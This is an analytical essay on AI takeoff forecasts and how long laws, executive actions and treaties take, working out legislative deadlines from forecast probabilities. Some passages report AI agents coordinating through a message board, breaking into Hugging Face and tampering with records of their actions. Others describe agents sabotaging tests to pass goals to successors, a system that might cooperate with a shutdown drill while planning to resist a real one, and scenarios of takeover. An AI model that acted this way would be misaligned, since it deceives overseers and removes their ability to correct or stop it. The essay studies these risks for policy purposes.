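Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters extrapolate from the wrong kind of task. Benchmarks use problems that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while research inside an AI company is much messier. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how well AI handles their employees' real work. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates based on capability indexes imply tasks 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

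Closing a gap of 33 to 41 times takes a little over five doublings, or about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Part of the gap may come from how task time is measured. METR's task lengths are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap of three or four times would take about eight months to close. By this rough estimate, a forecast of mid-2027 would move to between early 2028 and early 2029.

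Naam also finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and adding a fixed 20 months won't be enough. But a few months of data from a single company is weak evidence about a trend over several years.

Naam also argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration was the company catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain a lot of it. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because money also buys staff, data and experiments. A company that speeds up by spending more must keep increasing its budget at the higher rate to maintain that pace. AI progress has also accelerated before for reasons other than automated research.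 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Google DeepMind's experience differed from Anthropic's. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, The News International reported that the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A slower DeepMind would not rule out an early takeoff, since the date depends on the fastest company. But it does make it less likely that good coding models are enough to speed a company up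 as much as Anthropic.

The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, more than a decade later than the AI Futures Project's. But in "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Someone with a late median can still think an early takeoff is likely enough to plan for.

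### Counting back from a single date

Turning any of these forecasts into a deadline requires one more quantity, the gap between takeoff and the last useful moment. The gap is positive if a new rule can still help after takeoff begins and negative if it has to be in force beforehand. The deadline for enactment is then:

latest enactment date = takeoff date + gap − implementation time

Subtracting lawmaking time gives the latest starting date, as before.

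In this example, takeoff begins when SAR arrives and the gap is zero, so a rule has to bind developers by that day. The legislature needs 18 months to pass the law, and developers and regulators need another 15 months to put it into effect. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, and real gaps and lead times vary a great deal.

| Takeoff begins | Latest enactment | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
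| July 2027 | April 2026 | October 2024 |
| July 2028 | April 2027 | October 2025 |
| July 2030 | April 2029 | October 2027 |

In December 2026, these three dates call for very different action. If takeoff begins in July 2027, the law had to pass four months before METR's researchers arrived at Anthropic, and work on it had to begin before *AI 2027* came out. If takeoff begins in July 2028, a legislature has four months left to pass a law it should have started over a year ago, so it needs either a bill that is already well advanced or a much faster procedure. If takeoff begins in July 2030, a legislature could start as late as October 2027 and still finish on time.

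Lifland's SAR median moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single revision. If we use the middle of each year as the date, a legislator who followed the forecast would have moved from the bottom row of the table to the top. The deadline for enactment would have shifted from more than two years away to several months in the past, although nothing had changed in the legislature.

Every input shifts the deadline month for month, so a takeoff six months later and an implementation period six months shorter both make the deadline six months later. Legislators can't resolve the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, but they have some control over implementation. For example, they can decide whether a law takes effect when it is signed or the following January.

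### Using the whole forecast

A probability for each year captures what a forecaster believes about takeoff better than a single date, which leaves out most of it. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks SAR is fairly likely in 2027, more likely than not by the end of 2028, and possibly later still.

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster gives takeoff a 40% chance of beginning in 2027, 25% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 20% later, with each year's chance spread evenly over its months. With the gap kept at zero, a rule is in time if it binds before takeoff begins. A rule that binds from July 2028 therefore has a 47.5% chance of being in time: 12.5% for a takeoff in the second half of 2028, 15% for 2029 and 20% for later.

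| Rule binds from | Latest enactment, with 15 months to implement | Chance that it precedes takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | April 2026 | 80% |
| January 2028 | October 2026 | 60% |
| July 2028 | April 2027 | 47.5% |
| January 2029 | October 2027 | 35% |
| January 2030 | October 2028 | 20% |

The chance that regulation takes effect before takeoff falls gradually with delay, rather than dropping to zero the day after a deadline. Around the middle of 2028, each month saved adds about two percentage points, because a 25% chance of takeoff spread over 12 months is 2.1% a month. The gain is largest when takeoff is most likely, so a month saved adds 3.3 points during 2027 and about 1.3 during 2029. If a bill would otherwise bind from July 2028, a three-month delay lowers the chance by about six points.

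This forecaster's median falls in late May 2028, when the 40% from 2027 and another 10% from early 2028 add up to half. Forecasters often publish their median, but using it as the deadline would leave a 50% chance that takeoff comes before the rule is in force.

How early the rule should be depends on how much risk the legislature will accept. To be 80% confident that the rule will precede takeoff, this forecaster would need it in force by the start of July 2027, almost 11 months before the median. With 15 months for implementation, the law would have had to pass by April 2026. Starting in December 2026, lawmaking and implementation together would have to take about seven months instead of the 33 assumed here.

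The AI Futures Project's forecasters would need a rule even sooner, since they think SAR will probably arrive by the end of 2027. Erdil's forecast allows more time. If an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance of arriving before 2029, a rule that binds from January 2029 has about an 80% chance of preceding it, compared with 35% under the illustrative forecast. The comparison is rough, because AI better than any human expert probably comes some time after SAR. Still, to be 80% confident that the rule comes first, Erdil would need it only about 18 months later than the illustrative forecaster, although their medians are about 12 years apart. A cautious legislature should therefore care more about the chance of an early takeoff than about the median.

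The gap can also change these probabilities a good deal. If a rule has to be in force six months before takeoff to do any good, one that binds from July 2028 helps only if takeoff begins in 2029 or later, and its chance of arriving in time falls from 47.5% to 35%. If a rule can still help when it takes effect six months into takeoff, that chance rises to 60%. These are only the chances that the rule arrives in time, and a badly written rule could do so and still achieve nothing.

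### After a missed deadline

If a deadline counted back from a single takeoff date has already passed, legislation is pointless only if that date is certain. A law enacted in April 2027 that takes 15 months to implement would be a year late for a takeoff in July 2027, just in time for one in July 2028, and two years early for one in July 2030.

A legislature that started in January 2027 and took the full 33 months would have a binding rule in October 2029. The illustrative forecaster gives that rule about a 24% chance of preceding takeoff. If the legislature cut lawmaking from 18 months to six, the rule would bind from October 2028 and the chance would rise to 41%. Even the faster rule would come too late for a takeoff in July 2027 or July 2028.

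The odds also change as time passes. Suppose 2027 ends without a takeoff. With the 40% that the forecaster had given to that year ruled out, the chance that a rule due to bind from July 2028 would precede takeoff rises from 47.5% to 79% (47.5 divided by the remaining 60). Slow AI progress in 2027 would probably push the rest of the forecast later as well, which would raise the chance further. But the law has to pass by April 2027, so legislators would have to commit to it before they knew whether takeoff would happen that year. If they dropped the bill because it couldn't be ready by July 2027, they would have no rule even if takeoff came late enough for the rule to have preceded it.

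Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 takeoff allows, or if it assumes a 2027 takeoff and has no fallback if takeoff comes later. For legislation, that probably means pursuing measures that can take effect within months alongside a slower law for the years after.

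## The last moment at which a rule could still work

New rules could stop working years before takeoff starts or keep working for some time afterwards, but a deadline counted back from the start of takeoff assumes that they stop working on that day. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the date could be much earlier, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He thought people planning careers in AI safety should ask when those trying to reduce the risk will lose most of their ability to do so, rather than when AI will take over. If AI takes over in 2035 but nobody can do much to prevent it after 2030, work that only produces results in 2032 is wasted. That loss of influence might come years before obvious signs such as the world economy doubling in four years.

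Kokotajlo had researchers and campaigners in mind, and governments may lose their influence on a different day. A government can order a data centre to shut down, which no campaigner can do, so its influence should last longer. But it usually has to pass a law or sign an agreement first, which takes time that a researcher doesn't need.

### How influence could run out

Competition between developers could remove the chance to act before AI research is fully automated. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still contained and nobody knows how to make it safe, but other developers will soon build their own and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Automation makes this pressure worse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) explains that once AI does most of the research, the people still involved become the slowest part of it. Anthropic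 reports that about 80% of a session with its Claude models is spent waiting for human input. Each human check that a company removes therefore speeds it up more than the last one did, which makes the remaining checks harder to justify keeping. A law that binds every domestic competitor would relieve the pressure for as long as the government can enforce it. A race between countries is harder to stop because it takes a treaty, and negotiations would probably have to start before full automation.

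The spread of model weights is harder to undo. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, a company that built a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in January could expect a downloadable equivalent by May. Theft could be quicker, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government. A security rule meant to protect a SAR therefore has to be in force before the company finishes training it, which means before full automation. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of weights could also help preserve checks on power, because no single company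 or state would have the technology to itself.

A company or state could also become too powerful to regulate, probably after full automation. Chan and colleagues argue that courts, legislatures and rival states can restrain an actor only while it can't vastly out-think and out-execute them. A modest lead in military research could become a decisive one, and people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade important officials. All of this requires AI well beyond what is needed to automate research. But a weaker version could come much sooner. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly limited AI systems earn so much money that political opposition stops any law to slow them down from passing.

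The date on which AI systems could resist correction is the hardest to place. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle," in which an AI agent with unwanted goals helps train its successor, gives it the same goals, and sabotages the tests that would expose them. They stress that this doesn't depend on full automation. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a hacking test. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. People could still stop them, and as of November people still set the overall direction of research at the leading companies and approved major decisions such as releasing a model.

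The agents can therefore cause harm well before full automation, but they probably can't prevent a shutdown until around that time or later. Even so, if a misaligned agent has already corrupted its successor and the tests, people could spend months able to intervene without realising that they need to.

### The case for starting at AC

Members of the AI Futures Project were confident in August 2026 that a government should start strictly slowing development no later than roughly the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC). In their example, development at full speed takes 18 months to go from AC to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything (TED-AI), and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover. They estimate that good rules could lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. They chose these rough numbers to illustrate their proposal. If the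 numbers are right, a rule can arrive in time and still leave a very large risk.

Some members of the group thought that starting strict pacing immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or slightly good. They disagreed partly because they had different forecasts for AC, since a person who expects it within months has little reason to wait.

The main argument for waiting is that a slowdown before AC mostly delays AC and adds less time to takeoff itself. The AI Futures Project would rather have the time late in takeoff, when moving too fast is most dangerous and the AIs are clever enough to help with safety research. An early slowdown could also use up some of the American lead over China that would be useful later. That effect is less clear if Chinese spies can steal the leading models, because a faster American company would also speed up its rival, while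 a slowdown would give the company time to improve its security.

On the other hand, an early start sets a precedent and gives regulators some practice. It also doesn't depend on a future decision that might never come. The government could change its mind before AC arrives, or people might not agree that AC has arrived until AI has passed even more dangerous milestones.

Agreement that AC has arrived seems quite likely to come late. The group defines AC by what a company would do if it had to choose between human software engineers and AI coding. No company has to make that choice, so outsiders would have to guess. METR's judgment that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold also came late, after the August risk report. If agreement takes six months and takeoff lasts 18 months, a third of the takeoff will be over before anyone starts work on a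 response.

The whole group supports trying moderate pacing immediately. This seems a sensible compromise, because it would provide the precedent and the practice while giving up little of the lead over China. But someone would still have to decide when to move from moderate to strict rules, and would need evidence from inside the companies to make that decision.

### Detecting research automation from outside

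In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball expects AI research to be automated gradually and almost entirely behind closed doors, with no single event that everyone recognises. Companies often use their newest models for research before releasing them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants disagreed about how likely an extreme acceleration was, but broadly agreed that it was possible. It could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would not cover any of this internal activity.

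American law doesn't require much disclosure before then. According to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody has lost money or had their data exposed. California requires AI companies with revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess the risk of losing control of their systems. Toner and colleagues find that this law and the European Union's code of practice do little to reveal how far research automation has gone. They add that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses internally outside the EU.

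A bill in Congress would fill part of the gap. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, federal evaluators could ask developers how much AI-assisted work they complete without human review, and would test whether new models can do AI research on their own. George Whitesides, one of the bill's sponsors, says Washington is "essentially flying blind". But his co-sponsor's office says participation would stay voluntary, so a company with alarming figures could decline. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a stronger proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make this disclosure mandatory.

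There is a reasonable objection to requiring AI companies to share information. Some people at the CSET workshop who had worked in government said the companies were quite willing to share it informally. A legal duty could put the companies' lawyers in charge of what they share, and could fix a list of questions that soon goes out of date. But METR's visit to Anthropic is evidence in favor of a requirement. The company made cuts to the published findings, and Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

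The workshop produced a list of things to measure, which Toner and colleagues sort into three groups.

| What to measure | Examples | When it gives warning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI abilities | Finishing long or messy tasks, learning new skills on the job | Possibly before companies automate research | Few good measurements exist |
| Tests of AI research skill | Engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, setting strategy | Possibly before companies automate research | Tests are unlike real work, and the hardest skills lacked any |
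| What happens inside companies | Size of tasks given to AI, research spending, hiring, the gap between internal and released models | Possibly only afterwards | Companies keep the information secret |

The earliest warnings are the least realistic, and more realistic ones may come late. Toner and colleagues rank research skills from engineering at the bottom to strategy at the top. Full automation requires strategy, but there may be little evidence of progress on it until shortly before automation is complete, so they suggest watching how quickly AI improves at the lower-ranked skills. Even good data might not settle the argument, because people who expect rapid progress can treat any obstacle as temporary, while people who expect slow progress can treat any success as limited to easy tasks.

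A government also has to decide which reading should make it act. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their longer timelines once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's figures, which Pistillo and colleagues collect, make it hard to say whether this has happened. AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the company's research and development work, doing large pieces under close human direction. In August it "led" 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February, doing most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. Anthropic therefore passed the 50% mark some time ago if collaborating counts as substantial automation, but was about halfway there in August if AI has to lead.

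More metrics won't resolve this on their own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how much research money goes to equipment rather than people, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such figures lag behind events and that nobody has established which values would indicate too much risk. It also proposes checking whether a company's staff still understand the research, which none of Anthropic's published figures address.

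### Whether the window shuts at takeoff

Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. Their argument depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares the labour that better AI adds with the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

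Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. If a legislature began work on a bill on the day of full automation and took 18 months to pass it, the vote would come at about the time progress reached that speed.

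Several things could slow an AI takeoff. The data are limited, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. If larger models need proportionally larger experiments, better software alone probably can't sustain the acceleration. A single training run can take three months or more. Even a superhuman AI might not transform the world quickly, since it would have to wait for physical experiments and build supply chains. Toner and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI that is excellent at AI research might need a lot of new data before it could do much in other fields, which would give governments time to respond.

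Chan and colleagues also recommend that governments prepare measures in advance, including ways to pause particular research at a data centre, and activate them as evidence comes in. This would make little sense if no measure could work after takeoff began. The AI Futures Project goes further and thinks a slowdown is most valuable late in takeoff. The chance to write a new rule from nothing probably ends near the start of a fast takeoff, but a government that already has the power to pause development could use it for longer.

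Mowshowitz also seems to separate the two dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he considers a SAR in 2027 nearly as likely as not, but thinks it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. Some of the difference could be because a SAR might not arrive until December.

### A short takeoff and a long one

Takeoff looked slower a few years ago. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to automating all of them. Davidson's model measures progress in effective compute, which rises when developers spend more, when chips improve, and when better algorithms get more out of the same chips:

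effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that the second milestone would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, or four tenfold increases. Human effort alone would deliver about one tenfold increase every two years, so reaching the second milestone from the first would take eight years. Accounting for AI's help with research and modelling investment more carefully shortened this to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions, and the median fell to about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than 12 years.

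These figures aren't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 18 months, which starts from AC, but they are useful for seeing how much the length of takeoff matters. Suppose everyone takes six months to agree that takeoff has begun. A new law then needs 18 months to pass and 15 to implement, while a regulator that already has the necessary powers needs three months to use them.

| Length of takeoff | New law takes effect | Existing powers take effect |
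|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 21 months after takeoff ends | 9 months before it ends |
| 3 years | 3 months after takeoff ends | 27 months before it ends |
| 5 years | 21 months before takeoff ends | 51 months before it ends |
| 8 years | 57 months before takeoff ends | 87 months before it ends |

In an 18-month takeoff, only the existing powers help, but they cover the last nine months, when a slowdown is most valuable. In a five-year takeoff, a legislature could wait for clear evidence, pass an ordinary law, and still have almost two years to enforce it. But if rules stop working halfway through takeoff, the new law is in time only in the eight-year case, and in the 18-month case the existing powers take effect on the last possible day.

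A longer takeoff has other advantages. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that institutions would get more warning of each problem and could use trustworthy AI systems to help solve it. Many safety methods also rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, which works less well when each new model is far ahead of the last. But more time doesn't guarantee more political will. Kokotajlo's example, in which profitable AI systems defeat every attempt to slow them down, takes place in a slow takeoff, and a longer takeoff gives the industry more years to build opposition to such attempts.

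An early takeoff is also likely to be short. Forethought expects this because software improves faster than chip factories can expand, and AI will probably automate software first. Davidson's model has the same pattern. If human-level AI is easy to build, developers have less progress to make, and they can make it faster by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to the job. The model's median date for human-level AI was 2043, so a forecaster who now expects it much sooner should probably expect a shorter takeoff as well. That would leave less time for regulation both before takeoff and during it.

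Davidson also expected AI to go from human-level to superintelligence in less than a year, so even a takeoff lasting several years could be fast at the end. Most of the extra time would come near the beginning, when the systems are less dangerous and legislators may be less convinced that they need to act.

Naam's evidence that AI does much worse on messy real work than on benchmarks is a reason to expect a longer takeoff. If AI did 90% of the research instantly but people still did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the whole process would be at most ten times faster. Some participants in the CSET workshop expected bottlenecks like this to keep progress manageable and people closely involved. In that case, a regulator could still influence research through the people doing it.

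### Why a takeover has no clear date

The AI Futures Project proposes that regulators might one day limit each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover. They would first have to decide what counts as a takeover, since AI would probably gain power in many steps. The group suggests several thresholds. One is the death of more than a billion people, which everyone would recognise, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. Earlier candidates are the day a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre and the day the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies.

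The earlier lines are more useful for setting a deadline, but they are harder to agree on and still somewhat vague. A chief executive may have the authority to switch off a data centre, and staff who would carry out the order, but rely on an AI system for all the information used to decide whether to give it. It isn't obvious whether that executive is still in control. A successful shutdown drill wouldn't settle the question, because a system that planned to resist a real shutdown might cooperate with a test.

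Kokotajlo allows that influence might decline gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. In that case, the last useful moment depends partly on how much good a rule has to do to be worth passing. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of a takeover by 30 percentage points if it took effect in January, by 15 points in June and by three in December. A legislator who thinks the rule is worth passing only if it cuts the risk by at least 15 points has until June, while one who would settle for three points has until December.

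## How long laws and treaties take

Parliaments publish the dates on which they act, but the measured length of lawmaking still depends a lot on which date counts as the start. The cases below run from a few days to more than 13 years.

### The EU's 38 months

The European Union's AI Act, which has the fullest record of any broad AI law, took about 38 months to go from proposal to law. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022. Its negotiators reached a deal with the European Parliament on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, and the Council gave its final approval in May 2024. The Act became law that June and entered into force on 1 August.

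That is slow, but not unusually so for a large EU technology law. The Digital Services Act took 22 months and the General Data Protection Regulation took 51.

Very little changed on the day the AI Act entered into force, because its duties take effect in phases. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the phases as they now stand.

| Date | What starts to apply |
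|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring |
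| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, so the EU has delayed those rules by 16 and 12 months respectively. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities meant to oversee the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, and advises companies not to plan on another extension. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

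The postponement passed quickly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025, and the finished regulation is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. Legislators were editing an existing law, which is easier than writing a new one. As PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported, they also wanted to finish before the old high-risk rules started on 2 August, and they did so with six days to spare. If they had done nothing, rules they no longer wanted would have taken effect. A proposal to slow AI development lacks this pressure, because companies carry on as before if legislators do nothing.

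The delay doesn't affect the duties for the most advanced models, which matter most for takeoff. Their developers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission gained the power to fine them or have a model withdrawn in August 2026. That was 63 months after the Act was proposed, but legislators added these duties when the bill was already under way. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the duties became law in about 19 months, about half the time it took to pass the whole Act.

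### California and New York

California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that summer. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice.

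Wiener tried again with SB 53 on 7 January 2025. According to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the bill passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and became law on 29 September. The experts had published their final report in June. SB 53 is intended to implement their recommendations, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, which calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

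SB 53 took less than nine months from its introduction to pass and just under 12 to take effect. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the figures are almost 20 months and almost 23. The longer count seems fairer, since SB 53 would probably not have moved so fast without the fight over SB 1047 and the report that came out of it. SB 53 also has no shutdown requirement, and California has still not enacted that stronger rule.

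The sponsors of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act introduced it on 5 March 2025, according to the article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The legislature passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the negotiations in between. Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto the bill. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions.

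Hochul signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The law took almost 13 months to pass and will have taken about 22 in total to come into effect, even though New York could copy much of the text from another state.

CSIS also finds that, across the states it studied, the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones close to what the companies already do became law. SB 53 and RAISE both lost a requirement for outside evaluation before they were final, although Illinois has since approved a bill that includes one.

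### Congress at its ordinary pace

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a few durations for federal law, though they were not its main subject. The study used 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from AGORA, an archive kept by CSET. The last major activity on each document fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model had scored how thoroughly each one covered 24 kinds of risk and 14 sectors of the economy, and Hung and colleagues compared the scores with the judgments of 272 experts about which sectors are most vulnerable.

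In passing, they note that several of the enacted documents took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment. They give three examples:

- 664 days for a section on research fellowships in a flood-forecasting law, which mentions AI as a possible research priority
- 445 days for a law that sets up AI training for federal procurement staff
- 435 days for a section of a law against human trafficking

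Three examples don't establish an average, and Hung and colleagues don't give one. There was little to object to in any of the three, though, and none restricts an AI company. The earlier worked examples allowed 18 months for Congress to pass a law restricting some of the richest companies in the world, which looks optimistic if a bill for a training course took almost 15. But nobody was in much of a hurry for the training course, and small bills often wait to be passed as part of a larger one.

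Federal records also make Congress look faster than it is. A bill expires if it hasn't passed by the end of a two-year Congress, and its sponsors have to introduce it again under a new number. The time from introduction to enactment, measured separately for each bill, can therefore never be much longer than two years, even if people have been proposing the same thing for twenty.

### Three laws that took days or weeks

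Congress can move much faster than this in an emergency.

| Law | Emergency | Proposal reaches Congress | President signs | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 19 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 37 days |
| Bank rescue | Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 days |
| CARES Act | Covid-19 pandemic | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 days |

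The introduction dates in official bill records can make a law look slower than it was. The records list the CARES Act as introduced on 24 January 2019, a year before the pandemic, because the Senate put its text into an old House bill about a tax on health insurance. Congress passed the bank rescue in a mental health bill from 2007. Counted from the dates those bills were introduced, the two laws took 428 and 574 days. Some of the gaps that Hung and colleagues report could be distorted in a similar way.

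All three emergencies were obvious, and in 2008 legislators saw the effects of voting no within hours. The House rejected the bank rescue by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, the Dow Jones index fell 777 points the same day, and the House passed a revised version that Friday. It's not obvious that AI would give legislators such a clear and early warning. The most important events of a takeoff could happen inside a company, and visible damage might come only after it was too late for a law to help. A smaller disaster might come first, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. But the emergency also determines the subject of the law. Congress would probably respond to that attack with a law about power grids and hacking, which might not cover automated AI research.

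A text was also ready, or nearly ready. The Justice Department had wanted some of the powers in the PATRIOT Act for years. The Treasury's first proposal in 2008 was only three pages long, but its officials had sketched a bank rescue plan that spring. If Congress wanted an AI transparency law, it could already borrow the wording of SB 53 or RAISE. It would find much less to borrow for a law that slows AI research. Of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined, 38 mention the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and only ten of those set out detailed measures. Having a text ready is the easiest of the conditions to meet, because people can write a bill before there is support for passing it.

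The laws that passed quickly also had bipartisan support. President Bush and the leaders of both parties in Congress backed the bank rescue, though it still failed the first time. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1 and the CARES Act by 96 to 0. AI regulation has no such agreement yet. CSIS describes the Trump administration's position in mid-2026 as firmly deregulatory, though with limits that become apparent when a new model is alarming enough.

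The biggest difference may be that none of these laws told a powerful industry to stop doing what it makes its money from. Two handed out enormous sums of money, and the third gave the government more power to investigate people. A law to slow AI research would restrict the business of companies that can afford to fight it. An AI emergency could well produce a law within weeks, but I would expect it to contain money, security measures or reporting duties more often than a limit on research.

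### Acting without a new statute

A president can act in days by using powers that Congress granted long ago. But an executive order can only direct federal agencies unless a statute allows it to put duties on private companies. President Truman tested this limit in April 1952 by seizing the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

In 2026, the White House took about two months to respond to a new AI model, and its response was not binding. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS recounts that the White House then considered requiring developers to submit such models for government review before release. The order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme instead.

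Export controls were quicker and had more force. On 12 June the government issued a directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, a related model that Anthropic had launched for general use three days earlier. The Commerce Department can move this fast because export rules are largely exempt from the public consultation that most regulations need. But the controls cover transfers to foreigners. They give the government no clear way to stop the activity the window argument is about, which is an American company running a model on its own servers, with its own American staff, to do AI research.

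The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government more power over companies. It lets the president prioritise defence orders, allocate scarce materials and collect information about an industry. In October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT came out, President Biden used this last power to issue an order that made developers report training runs of more than 10^26 computing operations (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

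Using the same Act to stop a company from training a model would stretch its purpose, because Congress wrote it to increase industrial production. Most of its powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, and in 2024 the courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In *AI 2027*, the President's use of the Act stands only because nobody sues. In reality somebody probably would, but even Truman's illegal order stayed in force for some weeks, and a few weeks could matter in a fast takeoff.

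### Treaties

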